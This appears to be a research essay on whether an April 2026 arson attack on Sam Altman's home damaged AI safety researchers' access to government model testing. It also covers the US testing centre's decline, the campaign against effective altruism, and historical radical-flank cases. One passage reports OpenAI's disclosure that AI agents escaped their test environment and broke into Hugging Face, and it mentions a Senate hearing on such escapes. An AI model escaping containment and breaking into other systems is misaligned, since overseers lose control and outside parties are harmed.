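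But prosecutors and FBI agents don't hire model evaluators or negotiate testing agreements, and they would probably have said much the same things whether or not premise 5 was true. The people whose reactions matter most work at the Commerce Department, the White House and the companies. Any of them could drop a contact without telling the press, and their reasons would be harder to observe than their actions.

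Elmore's trip to Washington was an early test of the argument. She was on her way to prepare for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. The LessWrong post *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* had predicted that politicians would cancel such meetings. Elmore complained to Goldman that people had "smeared" her group by connecting it to the attack, and that she had to keep answering questions about it. But Goldman's article, published five days after the firebombing, doesn't mention any cancelled meetings. This is at best mild evidence against the prediction, because a campaigner might not volunteer that a politician had backed out.

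The table compares the main channels before and after the attack.

| Channel | Before 10 April 2026 | After | Reported reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May, and the first two stayed | National security, with Anthropic's Mythos model adding urgency |
| Director of the US centre | The Commerce Department was considering or had already chosen Collin Burns | Burns was out about two weeks after the attack | His ties to Anthropic, if the Washington Post was right |
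| Paul Christiano's role at the US centre | Head of AI safety | Transformer still gave him that title in July | None |
| UK AISI's early access to American models | Regular access by long-standing arrangement | It tested OpenAI's Astra, missed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September and regained early access in October | The White House wanted American agencies to test first |
| PauseAI US's meetings with Congress | Planned for around the time of the attack | Goldman reports no cancellations | None |

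Burns was removed about two weeks after the attack, but he reportedly lasted only four days, so he probably started after it too. This makes the timing of his removal less suspicious. The Commerce Department was apparently willing to put a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher in charge of AI testing while the firebombing was still in the news. It may have chosen him before the attack, but it had time to reconsider.

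OpenAI's behaviour is even harder to reconcile with premise 5. The LessWrong post had predicted that companies would cancel outside audits, and OpenAI had the most reason to do so, since the attacker had allegedly tried to kill its chief executive. But it kept its agreement with the US centre and let UK AISI test Astra before release. The foundation that controls the company then put Christiano on its board, despite his stark views.

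### Why the case was an easy one

What followed the firebombing is good evidence against the prediction that one act of violence would quickly end outside testing. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that violence makes officials and companies somewhat more reluctant to deal with safety researchers, because there were strong reasons to expand testing that spring anyway.

The White House's alarm over Mythos was the main reason for the May agreements. A government that suddenly needs to know what models can do is likely to sign more agreements, even if it has become slightly more suspicious of the people who test them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agreements were 90 per cent likely if officials ignored the attack and 75 per cent likely if it had made them somewhat warier. Someone who had considered the two possibilities equally likely should then raise the chance that officials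 ignored it only from 50 to about 55 per cent.

The announcement also came only 25 days after the attack. Five companies and a government department rarely negotiate access to secret technology that quickly, so the talks had probably begun before the attack. If so, the agreements show that nobody broke off the talks, which is less impressive than deciding to start new ones after the attack.

A testing agreement gives an institution access to models, but the argument about violence concerns particular people. The US centre could test models from five companies while quietly preferring job candidates who had never attended an effective altruism meeting, so fewer safety researchers might have access even as the number of agreements grew. Christiano's continued employment is some evidence against this, but he had been in the job for two years, and an official can ignore an application much more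 easily than remove an established expert.

The attack was also unlikely to provoke the strongest reaction, partly because it hurt nobody. If Altman or one of his neighbours had died, companies would have faced pressure from frightened employees and their families as well as from officials. The suspect also had no known link to either institute, and there is no sign that he had access to an unreleased model. An official who wanted to keep working with safety researchers could honestly say that the suspect had nothing to do with those researchers.

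An attack by someone who worked at an institute would threaten the channels more, but it wouldn't clearly test whether companies blame researchers in general for sharing the attacker's beliefs. If one of a company's government testers attacked an executive, the company would have an ordinary security reason to stop sharing its models. It would need to know whether the tester had stolen anything and why nobody had noticed the danger.

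A cleaner test would involve a fatal attack by a known member of the AI safety community who had never had access to models, at a time when governments felt no special urgency about testing. The attacker might work for an organisation that shares a major funder with many of the institute's researchers. If an institute then stopped hiring people with past ties to that funder but kept hiring equally qualified people without them, premises 4 and 5 would both look right. If its hiring didn't change, that would be strong evidence against premise 5.

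Even then, an internal email showing that an official dropped a candidate because of the attack would be better evidence than a year of hiring figures, especially at a centre so small that one resignation can noticeably change those figures. A court case, a congressional investigation or a leak might eventually reveal such an email. The prosecution of Moreno-Gama probably won't, since it concerns what he did and why. But a trial could put his messages and his fear of extinction back in the news at a time when the government was less eager for help with testing.

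## The 2026 campaign against effective altruism and the weakening of the US centre

In mid-September 2026, five months after the firebombing, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of President Trump saluting. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 argument inspired the movement, writes that he first took the post for satire. By then the US centre had lost two directors since April and had stopped publishing its evaluations. The timing alone does not show that premise 5 came true after all, a few months late, because the people involved gave other reasons for what they did, and some of the quarrels behind these events are older than the firebombing.

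### From Sacks's slogan to the memo

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was already blaming the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) describes this as Sacks's name for a billion-dollar plot by a shadow network of effective altruists. According to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), such arguments continued at a low level until September 2026.

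In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a software engineer, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts had 173 million views by 25 September. The Free Press Journal reports that two safety researchers at Google DeepMind announced soon afterwards that they were also leaving.

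On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the government and AI companies to coordinate on slowing development. He argued that no amount of competitive pressure could justify letting AI's abilities advance faster than the means of aligning and monitoring it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him within hours.

Trump did not. Two days later he told a technology conference, through the phone of Nvidia's chief executive, that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department's post followed. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). On 17 September, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described a government effort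 to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The timing makes it fairly clear that officials attacked effective altruism because prominent people had asked them to slow AI down. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety before it led to legislation. It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who complained that effective altruists used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military. His complaint seems to be about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, which began before the firebombing.

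The fullest statement of the campaign is a memo that circulated inside the White House in late September. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. Later news stories called it "a White House memo", but it is better evidence of what Trump's allies thought would persuade him than of official policy.

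The memo's author wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put foreigners ahead of citizens, and shrimp ahead of families. Some effective altruists do work on shrimp welfare. The author named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run a philanthropy that funded AI safety. The author called these connections "the Anthropic knot". Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists.

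### What the critics have found

Some of the connections are real. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published a detailed investigation of who pays and employs the people calling for a slowdown. In July, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, supported the letter. Encode's funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Both of these funders also support Redwood Research, a safety organisation that worked with the evaluator METR on the first independent report on the Hugging Face attack. That report then provided technical support for the case for a slowdown.

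The staff overlap too. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report on OpenAI's agents, used to work at Coefficient Giving, which is among Redwood's largest donors. Her husband, Paul Christiano, founded METR's original parent organisation and by November sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Investigators should disclose ties like this whichever movement they belong to, though the newspaper offers no evidence that this one affected the findings.

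Shared funding also matters to an official deciding how much to trust a warning. If five organisations with the same donor reach the same conclusion, that is not five independent opinions. The donor may have chosen them because they already agreed, and their staff probably read the same forums and went to the same conferences.

The newspaper's larger claim, that effective altruists planned the whole episode in advance, has much less support. Its evidence includes accounts on the movement's online forum and past romantic relationships. The newspaper also points out that Coxon posted his thread from an account less than a week old, 18 minutes after The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him. This is good evidence that he planned his publicity, but newspapers often agree on a publication time with people they interview, and planning an announcement doesn't make it false. OpenAI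 had also confirmed that the Hugging Face attack happened.

Critics also object to funders' influence inside government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives the example of Ben Buchanan, who helped write AI policy in the Biden White House while on loan from a Georgetown University research centre. Open Philanthropy gave that centre 97 million dollars between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep chip export controls that Buchanan had helped design. Senator Ted Cruz had argued in 2024 that officials on such loans might serve their organisations' funders instead of the public.

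Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and his senior staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The government also reimbursed Georgetown for his salary each month, so the donor was not paying for his time in the White House. The Examiner cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them, which is different from giving them orders. Still, such support gives a rich donor's preferences more weight in policy than a poor voter's.

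In an essay for The Free Press, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. On X, he also compared the movement to Marxism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

This charge is awkward for anyone who relies on seeming moderate. The critics object to unelected people from one movement having influence over AI policy, which is roughly what a channel into government gives them. A researcher who moves from an EA-funded centre into a government office is an example of what they object to, and her being polite and law-abiding does not reassure them.

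Hostility to effective altruism also extends well beyond Trump's allies. One Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. On the left, The New Republic criticises the movement for deferring to a chosen elite and for justifying concentrated wealth. A change of government would remove some of the movement's opponents from power, but a Democratic White House might well include a few others.

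### Who spreads the criticism

Defenders of AI safety reply that the campaign has rich and well-connected backers of its own. Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Posts in each category spiked just after Coxon resigned.

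Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working on the industry's behalf. Johnston names two such groups, Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, as well as Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this advocacy. But he found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left, and he accepts that safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny too.

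Johnston's data show that people with money at stake amplified the campaign, but not how much of it would have existed anyway. He searched for accounts that promoted the criticism, so the data can't be used to estimate what share of all critics had industry connections. One would also expect a spike after 173 million views if thousands of annoyed people had reacted on their own. Johnston clearly sides with the people under attack, although that doesn't make his list of groups wrong.

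Other replies point to the movement's charitable work. Singer points out that donors have given more than 2.6 billion dollars to charities that GiveWell recommends, and GiveWell estimates that the money will save over 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. These are good answers to the claim that the movement is a cult, but they don't answer the complaint about unelected influence, because a donor who has saved thousands of children from malaria could still have too much say over AI policy.

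The campaign does not seem to have reduced public fear of AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll, taken after the attacks on EA began, in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Robinson said in November that the movement was "on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York. He has an obvious reason to sound cheerful, but a movement in serious trouble would probably have struggled to draw people to a conference.

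### Whether the attacks of April played a part

If the firebombing of Altman's home had badly damaged safety researchers' reputation, their opponents should have been the first to bring it up. Dossier did so in April, but the Washington Examiner didn't mention it in a story published a week after the attack, and the Stanford Review leaves it out of a long list of grounds for suspicion. Johnston doesn't name violence as a line of attack either.

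The memo is more telling because its author plainly did not limit it to relevant material. According to Curi and Caputo, he listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" without directly tying them to Amodei, and also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster who was once the movement's best-known donor. An alleged attempt to murder a chief executive would have fitted easily into this list, but it is not among the items Axios describes. He may have left it out for tactical reasons, since a firebomb reminds readers that some people find AI frightening, or he may have seen no link between the suspect and effective altruism. Either way, the most hostile people in Washington apparently had more useful material than the attack, which is modest evidence against premise 4.

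There is also no known rule barring people with EA ties from government posts or from auditing AI companies. The official criteria for suitability and clearances do not mention the movement, and none of the passages Axios quotes from the memo proposes a ban. Officials would have little need for one, because the White House could remove Collin Burns without it. The pressure on auditors could be more indirect. A company that wanted to please the White House might avoid hiring METR while the president's allies were attacking it, even without a written policy.

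### Anthropic's quarrel with the White House

The memo's main target was Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, had been fighting the administration for most of the year. In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the day before to warn that users could bypass the models' safeguards.

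The two sides disagreed about nearly everything that followed. An administration official said that Anthropic knew about the weakness and released the models anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company first responded that there was no real issue. A source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to resolve the problem. In an earlier complaint, the White House said that Anthropic had given a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. The company's side replied that it had withdrawn the access without being threatened.

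Personal dislike probably made the dispute harder to settle. A source told Axios that the two sides "just speak in different languages". Some in the White House thought that Anthropic employed too many Democrats and "strange Californians". White House officials also advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Seeming strange can evidently limit a person's access to the president even if they are not extreme.

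The US centre had tested one of the disputed models days before Anthropic took it offline, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. Chris Fall, then the director, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to restore access. The government lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic then said that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*).

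The centre had access to the model and the expertise to assess it, but it barely affected the outcome. A safety researcher can still find out through the centre what a model does, but the people making the decision may not take her findings into account.

### Publication stops and the director leaves

About a week after Trump signed his June order on cyber testing, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who also said that White House officials had ordered the centre to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

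They described a struggle over who was responsible for testing models. The June order was a win for Cairncross and Bessent, who wanted testing to give more weight to security. Some other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman denied any split and said the entire administration was working closely together.

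OpenAI urged officials to preserve the centre's power. Premise 5 implies that a company whose chief executive had been the target of a firebomb two months earlier would do the opposite. OpenAI had its own reasons, having worked with the centre since 2024 and perhaps preferring a familiar civilian agency to the NSA. But if it had come to distrust safety researchers as a group, it could easily have let the centre weaken.

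Testing continued privately, so the researchers kept access to models. But they could no longer warn the public about what they found or show other scientists their methods. The halt in publishing may also make recruitment harder, because researchers usually build their reputations through published work.

Fall resigned in July, and neither he nor the department is known to have given a reason. He may have been frustrated, since he had watched other officials stop his centre's publications and largely ignore its work on Anthropic's models, but this is a guess. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while keeping his existing job. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

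### The move towards the White House

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leadership needed to be closer to White House decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the White House had helped run it since about April, though the Commerce official had an interest in presenting the department's loss of control as Lutnick's choice.

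The report did not name the three officials, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them came from the AI safety community. But the plan is hard to explain as a purge, because a White House that thought the centre's experts belonged to a cult would more likely dismiss them than give them offices near the president's staff.

On 8 November the Associated Press published what appears to be the last detailed account of the centre before December. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had lost staff, still had no permanent leader and had not resumed publishing. It is unclear whether the three officials had moved by then.

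Critics of the arrangement worry that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. If the centre concluded that a popular model was close to escaping its makers' control, it would have to report this to the office of a president who has publicly called that kind of danger a hoax. The president's staff could then decide who else heard about the finding.

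Others told the AP that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is reasonable, because the June episode suggests the centre suffered more from being ignored than from being controlled. An official who can easily speak to Kratsios in person may have more influence than one who publishes a careful report that nobody in the White House reads.

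The case is weaker for funding, because Congress sets the budget. According to Transformer, a $10 million loan spread over two years raised the centre's funds for 2026 to about $15 million. One bill would increase its annual funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed, and a draft of another would authorise $100 million. The president's support could help such bills, but it could also convince Democrats that they would be funding a branch of the White House.

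### Which cause best explains the centre's decline

The main possible causes overlap, and each explains some events better than others.

| Possible cause | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to effective altruism | The posts and the memo of September | The halt in publication, which came three months earlier, and the plan to bring staff into the White House |
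| The quarrel with Anthropic | The removal of Burns and the memo's focus on Amodei | A ban on publishing assessments of every company's models |
| Secrecy about hacking abilities | The classified tests and some of the halt in publication | Continued silence after the government finished its testing framework |
| Rivalry between officials | The removed announcement, the halt in publication and the October plan | The attacks on effective altruism |
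| Violence in April | None of the events, on the reasons people gave | OpenAI's support for the centre |

The need for secrecy is a respectable reason for some of this. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the June order at length but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which hacking methods the government can detect. A published assessment of a model's hacking skills could also help them. Models like Mythos made this concern more pressing than when the centre began.

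But officials said the halt would last while they carried out the order. They finished the testing framework in August, and the centre was still silent in November. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office also declined around the end of October to give a non-profit key documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached in September after a lawsuit. Some of those documents may be properly classified, but the centre probably learned something in five months that was safe to publish.

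Rivalry explains the pattern better, because Cairncross or his office was involved each time. He was among the officials who halted publication in June. In September his office asked American companies to withhold their new models from UK AISI, and it refused to release the documents. Under the October plan he would share control of the centre's senior staff. Each act had a plausible security justification but also gave his office more control over who tests AI models and who sees the results. It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether he was motivated by security or control, and he may not distinguish between the two himself.

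The campaign against effective altruism could still have contributed from September onwards. It may have made Commerce officials less willing to defend a centre whose best-known scientist is associated with the movement, or discouraged applicants who didn't want the president's allies to read their old forum posts. Neither effect would leave much of a record. But most of the damage to the centre came before the campaign peaked, so the campaign can't be the main cause.

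### Wider access to Congress

Members of Congress were seeking out effective altruists while the White House was attacking them. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, told New York magazine's Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. When he went to Washington in September to meet one representative, about six came to ask questions such as how much time was left. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview, also reports that the book had persuaded Representative Greg Casar to take the risk of extinction seriously.

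A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on AI agents that escape control. The witnesses included Chris Painter, the president of METR, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research. The online campaign had targeted METR by name only weeks before. One observer, whose account Mowshowitz reproduces, thought that most of the senators understood the subject well and that senators in both parties were concerned. One senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves. Both the observer and Mowshowitz wanted the hearing to go well, so their enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, though their bias doesn't affect the witness list.

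These meetings are hard to reconcile with premise 2. Soares's forecast, which is in the title of his book, is about as extreme as a forecast can be. Lawmakers wanted to see him because a real incident had made his warnings seem relevant and voters were paying attention. The interest may not last. Even after a record rise in public concern, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in the polling Mowshowitz cites.

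Testifying at a hearing gives researchers access to decision-makers, but not to unreleased models for testing. Congress could protect access to those models by giving the centre a permanent legal basis, more money and a duty to publish. Members had been asking since August why the centre's reports had stopped, and three months later the reports had not resumed.

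## What violence and suspicion did to insiders in earlier movements

The events of 2026 don't show how much one firebomb contributed to the US centre's troubles. Older movements provide more cases, and enough time has passed to see who regained access to government. Most research on these movements is about whether violence makes a cause less popular. The evidence about access comes from the histories of individuals.

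### What researchers have measured

Haines explains in *Radical Flank Effects* that a radical flank effect can change moderates' effectiveness as well as their credibility. Outsiders decide who counts as radical, so an official who can't tell PauseAI from Stop AI won't see either as a moderate group to favour.

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who first studied the effect systematically, collected the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. The National Urban League was the most moderate of them and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee the most radical. Donors gave the moderates more from 1957 onwards, while the two most radical groups' income generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. But Morgan (1990) points out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46 per cent of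 the income data was either estimated or missing. Haines also had no income figures for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, although his argument relies on those groups having frightened donors into supporting the moderates. Donors may simply have backed the groups that were winning.

Even so, these figures are more relevant to access than an opinion poll is, because a foundation officer, like a civil servant, uses their own discretion to choose among organisations and may have to defend the choice to a nervous superior.

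The largest historical comparison, Chenoweth and Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), found no such benefit. It examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to topple a government, expel an occupier or secede. Of the 48 campaigns during which an armed group was also fighting, 46 per cent succeeded, compared with 60 per cent of the other 58. The gap is small enough to be chance. The campaigns with an armed group also drew about 50,000 people at their peak, half as many as the others, and bigger campaigns won more often. Violence may have kept people at home, but poor turnout may also have persuaded some activists to take up arms.

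In *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2023) reviewed the later research and concluded that organised armed violence appears to reduce a movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed collective violence are more ambiguous. An attack by one man with a Molotov cocktail doesn't fit well into either category.

Experiments can isolate the cause better, but the groups they study are invented. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one campaign group, whose tactics and demands varied, and then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same. In the climate version, the first group either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Participants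 who read about the property damage and stone-throwing saw the moderate group as less radical and supported it more. The increase was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. Radical tactics had this effect far more consistently than radical demands did.

This result counts against premise 4. But the participants read about two separately named groups, one straight after the other, and nobody claimed that the groups were secretly the same. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents could weaken or even reverse the benefit by convincing the public that the groups are closely linked. Dossier's article tried to draw such a link after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

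Newer studies haven't settled whether extreme tactics help or hurt the wider movement. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment on 8,001 French citizens in which blocking transport or damaging infrastructure did not increase support for a moderate group and reduced support for climate policies. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two smaller studies, in Australia and Britain, in which extreme tactics hurt the activists who used them but not the wider movement. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested the effect on disputes over university catering and American fracking, and found that only the caterers' moderate critics gained support.

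Outside the laboratory, support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent between polls taken before and after a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil, a more radical British group known for blocking roads. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this as evidence that disruption has benefits. The fund has an interest in that conclusion because it pays for disruptive protest, and comparing two dates can't rule out other causes, but the result does at least concern real groups.

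Most of these activists blocked roads or damaged property, and violence against people seems to have a different effect. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, concluded that harm to moderates "seems more likely" when radicals are violent. The audience's politics matter too. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, a 2026 study of German news, reported that coverage of road-blockers made right-leaning commenters less favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future and left-leaning commenters more favourable. These changes mostly faded.

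Violence can also affect insiders through elections, because voters choose the people who appoint them. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5 per cent more of the vote. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, because rain in April keeps people off the streets but has no other obvious effect on how a county votes in November. This helps to separate the effect of a riot from the effect of whatever made it likely. He found that violent protests probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent and probably won Richard Nixon the election. Officials could lose their jobs as a result without falling under suspicion. But those riots took place in many cities, and a single attack is unlikely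 to decide an election.

None of these studies measured whether officials hired someone, returned a call or shared a secret. A poll averages many people's reactions, but an appointment may need several people's consent, and any one of them can block it. A shift in opinion that is hard to detect in a poll could therefore still hurt a candidate's chances. Suppose five officials must approve a candidate, and an attack raises each one's chance of objecting from 2 to 6 per cent. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects rises from about 10 to about 27 per cent.

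Officials also know more than the participants in these experiments, and may have worked with the moderates for years. So we can't estimate from these studies how likely officials are to cut off contact with moderates. But the studies suggest that much depends on whether officials see moderates and radicals as one group or two.

### Environmental and animal groups after the arson

The LessWrong debate about the environmental movement did not settle what happened to environmentalists who were already inside government. The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) and the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) were loose networks whose members burned laboratories, ski lodges and car dealerships. In 2005 a senior FBI official told a Senate committee that environmental and animal rights extremists were the country's most serious domestic terrorism threat. The FBI blamed them for more than 1,000 crimes and over $100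 million in damage, but no deaths.

Lawful environmentalists held senior government posts while the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) was setting fires. Bruce Babbitt, who had led the League of Conservation Voters, was interior secretary from 1993 to 2001. In October 1998 the ELF set fire to buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, causing about 12 million dollars of damage. Within weeks George Frampton, a former head of the Wilderness Society, was running the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. There is no sign that either man was held to account for the arson. Both left in January 2001 because George W. Bush had won the election. Environmental groups then found it much harder to get a hearing, but Bush's disagreement with them about energy is enough to explain that.

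Companies also kept talking to environmentalists. In January 2007, a year after prosecutors announced many indictments against ELF and ALF members, General Electric, DuPont and other big firms formed an alliance with the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Together they lobbied for limits on greenhouse gases.

Campaigners further from power fared worse. In 2001 several members of Congress asked national environmental groups in a letter to denounce eco-terrorism publicly. The FBI also opened investigations involving Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA). In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the bureau had not targeted the groups for their opinions, but that some investigations had a weak basis and went on too long. Agents had also classified some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism, which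 put people on a watchlist. This could seriously hurt a protester who later applied for a job that required a security clearance.

PETA had made itself an easier target by giving $1,500 to the ELF's press office in 2001, and critics were still bringing it up years later. The Humane Society of the United States, which condemned the arsonists, kept its influence. In October 2006 President Bush signed a law it had wanted, requiring disaster plans to provide for pets. The next month he signed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which the Humane Society had opposed because it feared the law would catch peaceful campaigners. So the Humane Society could still get a bill through Congress, but it couldn't stop Congress from punishing the movement's fringe with a law broad enough to worry everyone else. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* cites a similar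 argument by the scholars Gunderson and Charles, that destroying property helps governments justify repression.

One ALF crime was followed by a law giving outsiders a role in overseeing animal experiments. In 1984 raiders broke into a University of Pennsylvania laboratory where researchers were studying head injuries in baboons, and stole dozens of hours of videotape. PETA edited and publicised the tapes, which showed staff mocking injured animals. The government suspended the laboratory's funding in 1985. Later that year Congress required research facilities to set up committees to oversee animal experiments, with at least one outside member to represent the community's concern for the animals. Public anger about laboratory animals had been growing since an earlier scandal, so the burglary wasn't the only cause, and lawmakers were responding to the tapes rather than rewarding the burglars.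 The facility chooses the outside member, and can pick someone who has never been involved in animal activism.

This record is fairly good evidence that crimes by a movement's fringe don't have to shut out its respectable members, but it applies to AI only with some caution. Environmental groups had millions of members who voted and donated, so a politician who avoided them all would have lost votes and donations. The AI safety community is small enough that an official could avoid it entirely and lose little. And nobody who used ELF methods killed an executive, so we can't know how companies would have responded to a killing.

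### Loyalty investigations and the Oppenheimer hearing

American scientists in the early Cold War had committed no violence, but suspicion did them far more damage than arson did to environmentalists. In March 1947 President Harry Truman ordered a loyalty check on every federal employee. One ground for doubt was "sympathetic association" with any group on the attorney general's list of subversive organisations. The wording about association and sympathy in today's clearance rules descends from that phrase. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard of proof to a reasonable doubt about someone's loyalty.

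By a common estimate, federal agencies dismissed about 2,700 people between 1947 and 1956, and another 12,000 resigned. Some of those 12,000 would have left anyway, but if even a quarter left because of the investigations, then the investigations caused more resignations than dismissals.

The fear had a real basis. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 to passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. But Fuchs had passed his security checks, and later investigators spent much of their time on people who had done no more than attend left-wing meetings in the 1930s.

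Edward Condon directed the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, the US centre's parent agency. In 1948 a congressional subcommittee called him one of the weakest links in atomic security, though the Commerce Department's loyalty board had just cleared him. He stayed until 1951, then took a job in industry. In 1954 another board cleared him for secret work, but the Navy suspended the clearance within months and he gave up trying to regain it. Condon had passed every formal review that reached a decision, but his enemies could always ask for another. The bureau continued under a new director.

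J. Robert Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos during the war, and his brother, his wife and several of his friends had been communists. The Atomic Energy Commission knew most of this when it cleared him in 1947. He then chaired its General Advisory Committee, which in October 1949 advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead anyway, and Oppenheimer had made enemies, among them Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953.

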